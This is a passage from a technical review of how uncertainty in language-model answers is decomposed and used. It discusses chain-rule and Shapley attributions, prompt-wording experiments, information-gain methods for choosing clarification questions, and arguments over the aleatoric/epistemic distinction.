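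If the wording is considered first instead, the probability averages 0.7 under the first wording and 0.5 under the second, and 0.941 bits of uncertainty remain once the wording is known. Wording's share falls to 0.030 bits, and the attribute's share is 0.339 bits.

| Bits | Attribute first | Wording first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.296 | 0.339 | 0.317 |
| Wording | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
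| Remainder | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| Total | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The shares differ because the two factors interact. Wording has no effect on the colour questions and a large effect on the position questions. When the attribute is already known, the calculation measures wording's effect on each kind of question separately, so it captures the large effect. Otherwise it measures only wording's average effect over both kinds, which is weaker.

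In this example the attribute has the larger share in either order, but the order can matter much more. Suppose the first wording always gives "left" for colours and "right" for positions, and the second wording always gives the reverse. Knowing only the attribute or only the wording leaves the two answers equally likely. The factor counted first therefore has a share of zero, and the other has the full bit.

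Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the order based on how the factors depend on each other. If someone picks the attribute and then writes wordings to suit it, the attribute comes first. This advice is reasonable where such a dependence exists, but there is no natural order when every wording goes with every attribute, as in the tables above.

Averaging over all possible orders would remove the need to choose one. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) adopts this average for the same problem in causal models, because dependence on the order "introduces arbitrariness". The average is called the Shapley value, after a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The last column of the table shows it for the two factors here. The shares still add up to the total, but an average can hide an interaction. In the extreme case,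 it gives each factor half a bit, although neither has any effect on its own.

A second remedy is to give the interaction its own term, which is straightforward with variance instead of entropy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses this sort of decomposition. When an answer has two options and one has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the total in the example is 0.24. The attribute accounts for 0.09 of this, wording for 0.01, their interaction for 0.01 and the remainder for 0.13. This method doesn't require choosing an order for the sources. Yang and colleagues keep the chain rule because they consider the meaning of mutual information among three or more variables unsettled.

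Even if order did not matter, each source's share would still depend on the set of requests. If three quarters of the questions in the example named colours, the total would drop to 0.811 bits and the attribute's share when taken first to 0.239, although the model would be the same. The shares also depend on which property of the answers is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the output, the choice of model 41 per cent and repeated sampling from one model 11 per cent. For fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, the figures were 4, 51 and 34 per cent.

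### Which object is bigger?

Yang and colleagues tested their method on synthetic pictures. They took a simulator built for robot arms, removed the arm and placed two objects of different sizes on the table. They produced more than 1,000 scenes by combining colours, shapes, sizes, backgrounds and camera positions. GPT-4o then wrote questions that identified the objects by six attributes, with six phrasings for each attribute. The model under test answered each version ten times, giving 360 answers per picture. GPT-4o, which had the correct answer, sorted the responses by the object they picked and marked them right or wrong.

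The researchers calculated each term for each picture and compared it with the share of wrong answers. A correlation of 1 means that error rates rise in exact proportion to the term, and 0 means no linear relation. They also reported AUROC for detecting errors. They tested InternVL2-4B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, which have about 4 and 7 billion parameters.

| Term | Correlation, InternVL2 | AUROC, InternVL2 | Correlation, LLaVA | AUROC, LLaVA |
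|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.57 | 0.788 | 0.59 | 0.803 |
| Wording | −0.37 | 0.253 | −0.31 | 0.364 |
| Remainder | 0.01 | 0.486 | 0.01 | 0.476 |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.587 | 0.05 | 0.609 |

The attribute term found errors much better than the total did. Yang and colleagues explain this by the models' uneven skills. A model may be good at questions about colour and poor at questions about position, so its answers diverge on the pictures where the weaker skill fails.

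Wording showed the opposite pattern, with answers more often right when they changed more between rephrasings. The AUROC of 0.253 is far from guessing, since reversing the score would give 0.747. Yang and colleagues suggest that averaging over prompts can reinforce a model's biases instead of cancelling them. The pattern may also arise partly because, with only two possible answers, uncertainty is highest when half the answers are wrong. Above that error rate, the answers become more uniform, so uncertainty falls as errors rise. Error rates in the paper's plots reach about 80 per cent.

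Ten answers per version is also a small sample. If every version had a true probability of 0.5, chance differences between the samples would add about 0.06 bits to the wording term. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* warns that studies that ignore sampling noise can mistake it for an effect of the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variance in correctness into question difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and variation between runs, and treats its figure for the prompt as an upper bound.

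The exact correlations are somewhat uncertain. A scatter plot of the same test on InternVL2-4B shows 0.46 for the attribute and 0.17 for the total, so the gap is smaller there but still present. The reported p-values depend only on the correlation and the number of pictures, and they imply about 100 pictures for three of that model's four terms but about 30 for the attribute.

The researchers then used the terms to choose training data. For each term, they kept the 30 per cent of samples with the lowest uncertainty and fine-tuned the model on its own answers to them, without human labels. Selecting by the attribute term raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy from 63 to 73 per cent and LLaVA's from 58 to 79 per cent. Selecting by the total gave 60 and 62 per cent. Selecting by the wording term reduced accuracy to 41 and 38 per cent, worse than guessing between two objects, so a model can evidently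 give the same wrong answer however the question is phrased.

The gains from the attribute term are large, but someone first has to label a small set of answers as right or wrong to find out which term tracks errors.

### Arithmetic problems

The second experiment shows why that step is necessary. Yang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a model with about 9 billion parameters, arithmetic problems from the SVAMP collection. In one problem, Paige has 7 goldfish and 12 catfish, stray cats eat some, and 15 are left. GPT-4o wrote six versions of each problem with different names and animals but the same numbers, so Paige's fish became Tom's rabbits and hamsters. The researchers combined these versions with six chain-of-thought prompt designs, which ask the model to reason step by step before answering.

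| Term | Correlation with errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt design | 0.460 | 0.819 |
| Names and animals | 0.089 | 0.530 |
| Remainder | −0.525 | 0.291 |
| Total | −0.024 | 0.592 |

Here the design of the prompt was the useful term, and the surface details of the story hardly mattered. In the picture task, rephrasing the question had been misleading. Both factors concern how someone words a request, but their relation to errors had opposite signs, so a developer who applied the lesson of one task to the other would pick a bad score.

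The order of the factors also matters here. Yang and colleagues paired every prompt design with every version of the story, so the two factors varied independently. In that case, a factor's share is at least as large when it comes second as when it comes first. They took the names first, so prompt design got the larger of its two possible shares on every problem. They don't report the correlation for the other order. They say that fine-tuning on answers with a low prompt-design term improved accuracy, but give no figures.

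The most surprising result is the remainder's AUROC of 0.291. The remainder is very close to semantic entropy averaged over versions of the question, and semantic entropy predicted errors well in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, which included school mathematics. Gemma may have behaved differently under these prompts. The automatic grading may also be the cause, because the grading instructions printed for the arithmetic task are those for comparing two objects in a picture. The result needs to be replicated with other models before anyone concludes that ordinary semantic entropy tends to be lower for wrong answers on arithmetic.

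Both experiments used small models, and the picture task was synthetic, with one question and two possible answers. They show that the total can hide parts that change in opposite directions, but they are weak evidence about which parts will be informative for the much stronger models of 2026 or for real photos.

### Factors that change the right answer

The chain rule works for any factor, even a coin toss. Yang and colleagues therefore require that a factor not change the right answer, though it may influence the model's answer. Anything that does change the right answer belongs to the input x.

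The model's weights pass this test because retraining does not change which object is bigger. Wording and attributes pass as long as each version still asks about the same two objects. In the arithmetic task, names pass because changing them leaves the numbers the same.

Clarifications fail because they can change the correct answer. The president of "this country", for example, depends on which country the clarification names. Yet Yang and colleagues list Hou and colleagues' clarifications as a special case of their framework. Their own illustration has the same problem, since they clarify the question "In the image, is this object larger than another?" by adding that it refers to the red object, and a different object could require a different answer. They also list the image as a possible further application, although changing the image can change which object is larger.

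The formula still holds in these cases, but the terms no longer mean the same thing. If the driver's request omits the hour, a perfect model should answer "no" when a clarification says it is day and "yes" when it says it is night. If day and night are equally likely, its clarification term is one bit. Once the model knows the hour, rephrasing the question should not change its answer, so its wording term is zero. A large clarification term can therefore mean that the model understands the request, while a large wording term always indicates a fault.

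Applied strictly, the rule brings back a division much like the old one. Disagreement over factors that pass the test comes from the model, and the two-kinds view already counts it as epistemic, while disagreement over other factors may come from the request. The framework therefore adds useful detail about epistemic uncertainty, such as whether the wording or the named attribute causes the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the two older categories were mistaken.

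Researchers who measure other things with language models have set a similar but stricter rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* borrows from survey research, where two wordings of a question are interchangeable only if they measure the same thing. It requires prompt variants to keep the task, answer format, scoring method and level of reasoning constant. Yang and colleagues' six chain-of-thought designs might break this rule if some elicit more reasoning than others.

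Another option is to give ambiguity its own term, defined by what a clarification would change. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) calls this specification uncertainty. It points out that the usual decompositions hold the input fixed and do not consider how clarifying it would change the uncertainty. For models that also take images, *CoMet* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one term for ambiguity that comes from the task or prompt and another for how many plausible answers still fit the input once the task is settled. The second term is close to output variability and would cover the request to name any city in France. Chun and colleagues train a small additional module to estimate both terms without generating any answers, whereas Yang and colleagues needed 360 answers for each picture.

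### Lists of sources

Several surveys support separate names for separate sources of uncertainty but don't propose a single formula to measure them all. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish four dimensions. Input uncertainty comes from an ambiguous or incomplete prompt, and reasoning uncertainty from the steps between question and answer. Parameter uncertainty comes from gaps or errors in what the model learned. Prediction uncertainty is the variation between repeatedly sampled answers to the same question, such as one about the side effects of an experimental drug.

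*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives its list from the stages of text generation. Variation can come from the input (input uncertainty), the weights (parameter uncertainty), the next-token probabilities (token-level uncertainty) or the choice of tokens (decoding uncertainty). The last two are easy to confuse. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, token-level uncertainty is 1 bit, but a program that breaks ties by a fixed rule will still produce the same text every time. Decoding uncertainty arises only when the program draws tokens at random.

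In *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) keep "aleatoric" for ambiguous prompts and "epistemic" for missing knowledge or reasoning ability. They add surface-form uncertainty for trouble with unusual words or phrasing and operational uncertainty for slips while the model generates an answer. Other researchers distinguish only input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness.

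| Where the uncertainty comes from | Liu and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or incomplete request | Input | Input | Aleatoric |
| Rephrasing with the same meaning | Input | Input | Surface form |
| Gaps in what the model learned | Parameter | Parameter | Epistemic |
| Several steps of reasoning | Reasoning | A result of the other four | Epistemic or operational |
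| Spread of next-token probabilities | Prediction | Token-level | No separate entry |
| Random choice of tokens | Prediction | Decoding | Operational |

The lists treat the request and the model's knowledge as different sources, but they differ on reasoning. Liu and colleagues give it a separate entry, while Ou and colleagues regard uncertainty in reasoning as a consequence of uncertainty that enters elsewhere and accumulates from step to step. The second treatment seems better for a list of origins, because a wrong step must come from the request, the weights or the sampling. A separate entry may still help a developer who wants to find where a long solution went wrong.

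Both surveys put ambiguity and wording sensitivity under "input", although Yang and colleagues' rule distinguishes them. Liu and colleagues label input uncertainty aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve an ambiguous prompt. But they also include a method that paraphrases prompts and inserts meaningless tokens to expose the model's sensitivity, and a perfect model would ignore such changes. The shared heading shows where the variation entered, but not whether the user or the developer should address it.

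The entries on these lists overlap, unlike the terms of the chain rule. In Ou and colleagues' account, input and parameter uncertainty both affect the token probabilities, so a measurement at the token level already includes them, and adding up the four would count some uncertainty twice. For example, if a model never learned which of two versions of a protein is right, its token probabilities are spread between them and its sampled answers differ, so this case could go under three of the four headings.

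None of the surveys really replaces the classic split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Liu and colleagues call the two categories insufficient on their own, but label each of their four dimensions as aleatoric, epistemic or mixed. Ou and colleagues consider the split "too crude" but also a conceptual foundation, and they relate their own scheme to it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* covers omitted context, users' typing errors and outdated training data using only the two categories. The identity for expected loss can also account for decoding if q is the distribution of the answers that users finally receive. So the lists mostly supplement the classic split by classifying uncertainty by source as well as by kind.

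Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uncertainty*, go further than most in rejecting the traditional categories, in which they include a third for distribution shift. They divide uncertainty over a model's life cycle into operational uncertainty, which arises anywhere from data collection to inference, and output uncertainty, which concerns whether a reader can rely on the text. For example, a doctor may receive several possible diagnoses with no evidence for any of them. They use "operational" much more broadly than Guo and colleagues do, so naming sources separately has not yet produced a shared vocabulary.

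Beigi and colleagues also point out that, for any scheme of this kind, researchers can check whether a score predicts wrong answers, but there is generally no established ground truth for how much each source contributed. Guo and colleagues' measurements illustrate the problem. They have a model paraphrase a question, clarify it, answer it and then check its own answer. Their epistemic score, the entropy of the checked answers, identified questions with low accuracy very well, with an average AUROC of 0.868 to 0.955 on three sets of questions. The surface-form score reached only 0.504 to 0.611 and the aleatoric score 0.448 to 0.526. Guo and colleagues plausibly attribute these weak results to the questions being short and clear. However, neither of the two weaker scores takes the model's answers into account. The surface-form score measures how much the paraphrases differ from the original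 in wording, and the aleatoric score measures how far the clarifications differ from the paraphrases in meaning. A question could therefore get a high surface-form score even if the model answered every paraphrase the same way.

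## The view that epistemic uncertainty covers whatever further information can reduce

Nguyen-Hien, Teh, Ivanova and Lee (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it. An experiment can be more training, a question to the user, a web search or a new prompt template. Whatever uncertainty remains after all of these is aleatoric in effect. A chatbot needs this distinction as well as labels such as "input uncertainty", which identify only the source of a doubt. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize existing work for mostly measuring total uncertainty and rejecting doubtful answers, even when the system could have resolved the doubt.

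### Expected information gain

The framework comes from the statisticians Dennis Lindley (1956) and Morris DeGroot (1962), who treated an experiment as a way to learn about an unknown quantity. Suppose a baker wants to know whether her family likes vanilla, almond, lemon or coffee cake best. Her beliefs form a probability distribution over the four flavours, and its entropy measures how unsure she is. The family tastes a cake and calls it delicious, bland or abhorrent, and she updates her beliefs. The information gain is the entropy before the tasting minus the entropy after it.

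She has to decide on a tasting before she knows the verdict, so she averages over the possible verdicts. With θ for the unknown quantity and e for the result of the experiment, the expected information gain is

EIG = H(θ) − E_e H(θ | e) = I(θ; e)

This is mutual information again. A surprising verdict can leave the baker less sure than before, but the average gain is never negative.

The same calculation applies to questions. Suppose "Can I park here?" could refer to a car by day, a car at night, a van by day or a van at night, all equally likely. The uncertainty is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Either answer to "Is it day or night?" leaves two equally likely readings, or 1 bit, so the information gain is 1 bit. If the question is instead "Is it a van by day?", a "yes" has a probability of 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty, while a "no" leaves three equally likely readings, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The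 average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, so this question gains about 0.811 bits.

The result also depends on what θ stands for. If the sign bans every vehicle by day and admits every vehicle at night, the four readings give only two different answers, so the answer carries 1 bit of information.

| Question to the driver | Gain about the reading (bits) | Gain about the answer (bits) |
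|---|---|---|
| Is it day or night? | 1 | 1 |
| Is it a car or a van? | 1 | 0 |
| Is it a van, by day? | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Which of the four is it? | 2 | 1 |

Nguyen-Hien, Teh, Ivanova and Lee measure how much adding text to the prompt is expected to reduce the entropy of the answer. Their formula is H[y | x] − E_c H[y | x, c], where x is the prompt, y is the answer and c is any added text.

### Three kinds of uncertainty about the prompt

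They name three kinds of reducible uncertainty, depending on what c contains. Intention uncertainty comes from ambiguity in what the user wants, so c is a clarification, obtained by asking the user. Presentation uncertainty comes from the prompt template, and choosing a template that is clearer to the model reduces it. Demonstration uncertainty comes from the in-context examples, and better examples reduce it.

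They reinterpret a 2022 method by Sorensen and colleagues for choosing prompt templates without knowing the correct answers. The method picks the template under which the model answers each question confidently but gives different answers to different questions. Confident answers can still be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' picture task, fine-tuning on the answers that varied least with wording lowered accuracy to below chance.

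The framework also covers missing facts. Du and colleagues (2024) added passages to questions about a particular entity, such as what a country's capital is. If the passages greatly reduce the entropy of the answers, the model's knowledge of that entity is probably weak, and a search would be sensible.

The weights are only one of the things researchers can vary. With a fixed set of training data they were the only one, which explains why researchers came to equate epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about weights. In machine learning, "data uncertainty" usually means the irreducible part of uncertainty, but in active learning, where a researcher chooses which new examples to label, it means the reducible part.

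### The same doubt can change kind

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* keeps Hou and colleagues' calculation but calls disagreement between clarifications epistemic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that it is contradictory to call this disagreement irreducible and then ask the user to reduce it. By the same reasoning, they reverse Ling and colleagues' labels and treat the entropy that persists across every set of in-context examples as aleatoric, because no choice of examples can remove it.

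The boundary therefore "depends on the experiment apparatus available". Suppose the driver's missing hour accounts for 1 bit of uncertainty. A chatbot can ask for the hour, so the bit is epistemic. If the same model processes stored requests overnight, it has nobody to ask, so the bit is aleatoric. If it can read the time stamp on the photo, the bit is epistemic again, although the weights and the driver's words have not changed.

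This definition is close to Sale and colleagues' defence of the classic split, which also holds that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the setup. But their defence lets a researcher hold the input fixed and call uncertainty about the missing hour aleatoric, while the new definition counts it as epistemic whenever the system can obtain the hour. The drawback is that nobody can classify a request's uncertainty without first listing the system's tools.

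When a system has several tools, the effectively aleatoric part is the total entropy minus what all the tools can remove together. If the sources vary independently, this joint reduction is at least the sum of the separate reductions, and it can be larger. In the earlier example where a change of wording reverses the model's choice for each attribute, knowing either the wording or the attribute alone removes no entropy, but knowing both removes the full bit. Nguyen-Hien and his co-authors state that the separate reductions add up to the joint reduction for independent sources, which is not true in general. Testing tools one at a time can therefore make uncertainty look less reducible than it is.

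### Readings the model does not think of

A system has to estimate the gain before the user replies, so it uses clarifications that a model generates. If the model generates only clarifications about cars, the system considers two readings instead of four. It then calculates an expected gain of zero for "Is it a car or a van?", although the true gain about the reading is 1 bit, and the calculation doesn't show that any readings are missing.

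Nguyen-Hien and his co-authors acknowledge that someone must name the possible sources of uncertainty in advance. They also discuss the objection that Bayesian methods cannot deal with unknown unknowns because they need a probability for every outcome. They reply that a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so an unforeseen reading becomes a rare event. This is correct in principle, but in practice a program estimates the gain from a small sample. If a reading has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 20 will include it about 0.2 per cent of the time. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found that models put far too much probability on a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) similarly reports that its own method can miss readings that the model would have answered if someone had spelled them out.

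Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, measured how much such omissions lower accuracy. They had twelve models write programs to answer questions about data tables. One question was "Which districts had the most withdrawals?", where "most" could refer to the number of withdrawals or the total amount. Each model first listed, as questions, the decisions it considered open. A second model, which could see a reference solution, answered those questions, and the first model then wrote its program. Accuracy rose for all twelve models, including from 72.4 to 81.7 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

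Hu and colleagues then traced the remaining failures of four models. The largest group, between 38.6 and 72.2 per cent depending on the model, came from decisions that the model never asked about. These shares are approximate, because a language model assigned the causes and people checked only a sample. The models did not compute information gain, but a program that did would depend on the same ability to think of alternatives. Giving three of the models a checklist of five areas to inspect, such as which records to include and how to treat ties, raised accuracy by 9.7 to 18.0 percentage points over an open-ended request for questions.

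Users may also be unable to answer. If half of all drivers don't know whether their vehicle counts as a van, "Is it a car or a van?" yields an average of only 0.5 bits about the reading, less than the 0.811 bits from a lopsided question that everyone can answer. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, assume truthful answers and treat replies such as "I don't know" as random noise, which they leave out of their model. The general formula can include such replies if the system predicts how often they will occur.

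### Tests of question selection

Kobalczyk and colleagues published the main early test, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss. In the guessing game described below, the method of Kobalczyk and colleagues has the model propose 20 possible solutions and five questions. It works out what the answer to each question would be under each solution, then selects the question whose answers have the highest entropy. If all solutions are equally likely and each determines a single answer to a question, this entropy is the expected information gain, and among questions with the same number of possible answers, the best one splits the solutions into equal groups.

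They tried this in a game of guessing an animal from ten yes-or-no questions, scored from 0 to 10, and in programming, where each question proposed a test case for the user to confirm or reject. The table compares it with the model's own first choice of question. The programming figures are the percentage of programs that were correct after four questions.

| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo, own choice | By gain | GPT-4o-mini, own choice | By gain |
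|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing animals (score) | 4.9 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| HumanEval, simple programs (%) | 70.8 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| APPS, harder programs (%) | 62.4 | 71.3 | 62.9 | 75.3 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the advantage is smaller for more capable models. It fell from 14.8 points to 1.9 on HumanEval, but rose from 8.9 to 12.4 on APPS. In the animal game, GPT-4o-mini reached 6.6 simply by picking the best of five questions it had written. Both models are now old, so it is unclear how large the advantage is today.

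Nguyen-Hien and his co-authors also address the objection that Bayesian methods rest on an arbitrary choice of starting beliefs. They reply that for clarifications one can sample from the language model itself, although they concede that the problem remains for matters beyond its knowledge. But when Kobalczyk and colleagues weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities instead of equally, the scores fell from 6.2 to 4.1 and from 6.8 to 6.0, so the model's probabilities were a worse starting point than equal weights.

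Choudhury and colleagues improved on equal splits by accounting for questions whose answers stay uncertain even when the solution is known. In their example, a player trying to identify a famous person considers asking whether that person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who the person was, so the question gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits. With GPT-4o and 100 celebrities, the full calculation led to the right person in 86 per cent of games, compared with 63 per cent for equal splits and 45 per cent for simply asking the model for a good question. The advantage was smaller when the task was to learn someone's taste in films.

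Their results also depended on whether they built the probabilities by sampling a person first and then an answer, or the reverse. Mutual information is symmetric, so the order should not matter, but a language model's probabilities are not consistent enough for this to hold. In the celebrity game, sampling the answer first succeeded in only 55 per cent of games. An estimate of "reducible uncertainty" therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of method.

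The same principle works with images. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) uses expected information gain to choose which questions to ask during an image search, such as whether the background should stay the same.

### Fewer bits and better answers

Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 proposal have since tested information gain against an alternative. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) estimate how much asking a question would improve the response, then subtract the burden on the user of reading and replying. They call the expected improvement the value of information. Information gain is the special case in which the only goal is to become more certain.

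They compared the two on ambiguous questions with simulated users and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Each question took up a smaller share of a larger word budget, so both methods produced more questions when the budget was larger.

| Word budget | Questions, by gain | Score, by gain | Questions, by value | Score, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.96 | 0.526 | 1.94 | 0.537 |
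| Middle | 6.88 | 0.523 | 4.43 | 0.551 |
| Largest | 9.06 | 0.536 | 5.57 | 0.553 |

Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495. The two methods scored similarly, but the one based on information gain kept asking questions after its answers had stopped improving. Its best score, 0.540, came at the third of seven budgets, with 5.32 questions. It measured certainty about what the user meant, so it would have counted "Is it a car or a van?" as useful even where the sign has the same rules for both. The 2025 formula avoids this by measuring certainty about the answer, but it still gives the same weight to a bit that decides whether the driver's van is towed as to a bit that decides between two equally good car parks.

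A system can also help without reducing uncertainty about the user's intention. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often replied immediately with a long answer that covered several interpretations of the request. With more than minimal reasoning, it outscored the methods that asked questions. The grading did not penalise length, which favoured such answers.

Asking the user to clarify a question cannot make up for facts the model lacks either. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), supplying the intended reading improved Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers much more than Qwen3-8B's, because some models lacked the knowledge to answer even once the question was clear. The paper therefore lets a system abstain as well as ask.

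Finally, Nguyen-Hien and his co-authors consider the opposing view that larger models will make such methods unnecessary. They reply that people will keep writing ambiguous requests and that some knowledge hardly appears in text. More capable models may well guess the driver's meaning more often, but the request still doesn't include the hour, so the system needs some way to find it out.

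## The view that the two labels should be set aside

A chatbot can ask the driver for the hour without deciding whether its uncertainty about the hour is aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the two labels do not suit conversations of this kind. They want researchers to study how a system notices missing information, asks for it and explains any remaining doubt. They begin with much simpler settings, where they find that common definitions of the two terms already contradict each other.

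### Conflicting definitions

Suppose a model has to answer one yes-or-no question, and its training has left only two possibilities, that "yes" is certainly right or that it is certainly wrong. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models, which the classic formula measures. By this definition it is at its maximum here, because the two possibilities give opposite answers. Others define it by how many models remain plausible. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that it must then be close to zero, because training has ruled out every probability between 0 and 1. Still others measure it by how far an input lies from the training data, and they could not give a figure without knowing how many similar questions the model had seen.

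Kirchhof and colleagues inferred the near-zero figure from the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues, and it may be too low. According to Alamri and colleagues, one of those axioms requires epistemic uncertainty to rise as the plausible probabilities spread out, and no two probabilities are further apart than 0 and 1. The definitions still conflict, because Wimmer and colleagues reserve the highest score for complete ignorance.

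Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. Suppose a sign allows parking in the morning and evening but not at midday, and drivers ask equally often about all three. A simple model that can only make the probability of "yes" rise or fall steadily through the day does best by giving 2/3 at every hour, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty however much data it gets. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains under the best model of a chosen type, so they would count all 0.918 bits. Others count only the variation in the correct answer at a given hour, which is zero because the hour determines the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point with a straight line fitted to curved data, and warn that an engineer who labels the remaining uncertainty aleatoric may never try a better model. Because many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the total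 minus the aleatoric part, disagreement about the aleatoric part also changes the epistemic part.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Even with an agreed definition, the two estimates can carry much the same information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the classic formula to twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including ensembles. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put all the photos in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. They add that the two estimates were about equally good at spotting unfamiliar images and at predicting where human labellers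 disagreed.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photos are rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the output of an ordinary single network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. This score was the best detector of corrupted photos and was unrelated to disagreement among human labellers.

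This counts against the formula more than against the two concepts, since one can evidently measure unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately. However, the Mahalanobis score had an unfair advantage because the researchers had tuned it on photos with the same degree of corruption as the test photos. It lost its lead when the corruption was one level stronger. All the experiments used image classifiers, so the correlations may not hold for language models answering in free text.

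Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing a score for each task instead of looking for the true aleatoric or epistemic value. Different methods did best even on closely related tasks. Evidential deep learning methods were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also made more mistakes, so they had no advantage when the system could abstain on doubtful photos. Two other methods ranked errors no better than an ordinary network but were much better calibrated. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a system that needs neither label. It uses one score to detect inputs too far from the training data and another to detect when the classifier is undecided, and it can abstain based on either score.

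### One gap at two moments in a conversation

Their argument about chatbots does not depend on any estimator. If x_t is the text of a conversation up to turn t, then x_1 contains the driver's question and photo but not the hour. x_1 alone does not determine the answer, so the uncertainty is irreducible and aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask for the hour, which x_2 will then contain, so the same uncertainty is also reducible and epistemic. The driver's question and its right answer stay the same between turns.

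Defenders of the classic split reply that adding the hour creates a new input. Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this reply. A new column in a data table changes the kind of input the model accepts, so it would be no surprise if the labels changed too. A chatbot accepts any text from the start, so a user's reply only moves the conversation to another point in the same input space. This weakens the comparison with added features, but defenders can still say that each point has its own distribution of right answers.

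Kirchhof and colleagues take this argument from *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on the safety of engineered structures. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (their spelling) if the modeller foresees no such way. In a conversation, uncertainty about the missing hour is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions, and aleatoric from then on. If the chatbot later comes up with another question, the label changes back. Kirchhof and colleagues read the 2009 paper as saying that the choice of label is subjective, and that modellers use it only to tell other people which uncertainties they intend to reduce. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly observes that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines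 as knowledge.

Researchers on other sides of the debate accept much of this. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* also cites the 2009 paper for the idea that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model, and Sale and colleagues defend the split as relative to a stated setup. They disagree about whether such a relative label is still useful. If the label depends on what the system can do, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, it can help the chatbot decide whether to ask. The case for setting the labels aside is strongest if the label depends instead on whether the chatbot is going to ask, because then the decision has to come first and the label only records it.

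Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen wanted to keep the labels. They found it useful to know which uncertainties someone could reduce, but they considered it more important that epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other. Suppose ten drivers ask about the same new sign, and each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all come from one gap in what the model has learned about the sign, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, so a total uncertainty score for each answer would not show the difference. This is a reason to separate chance from missing knowledge even if nobody plans to reduce either.

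### Unclear tasks and missing context

Kirchhof and colleagues group the gaps in a request under underspecification and divide them into two kinds. Task underspecification means that the system does not know what the user wants done. With t for the task, Kirchhof and colleagues write

P(y | x) = Σ_t P(y | t) P(t | x)

using an integral in place of the sum. P(t | x) is the probability that someone who sends x wants task t, and P(y | t) is the probability of answer y once the task is known. Strictly, P(y | t) should be P(y | t, x), because knowing that the driver wants a ruling on parking does not help without the photo.

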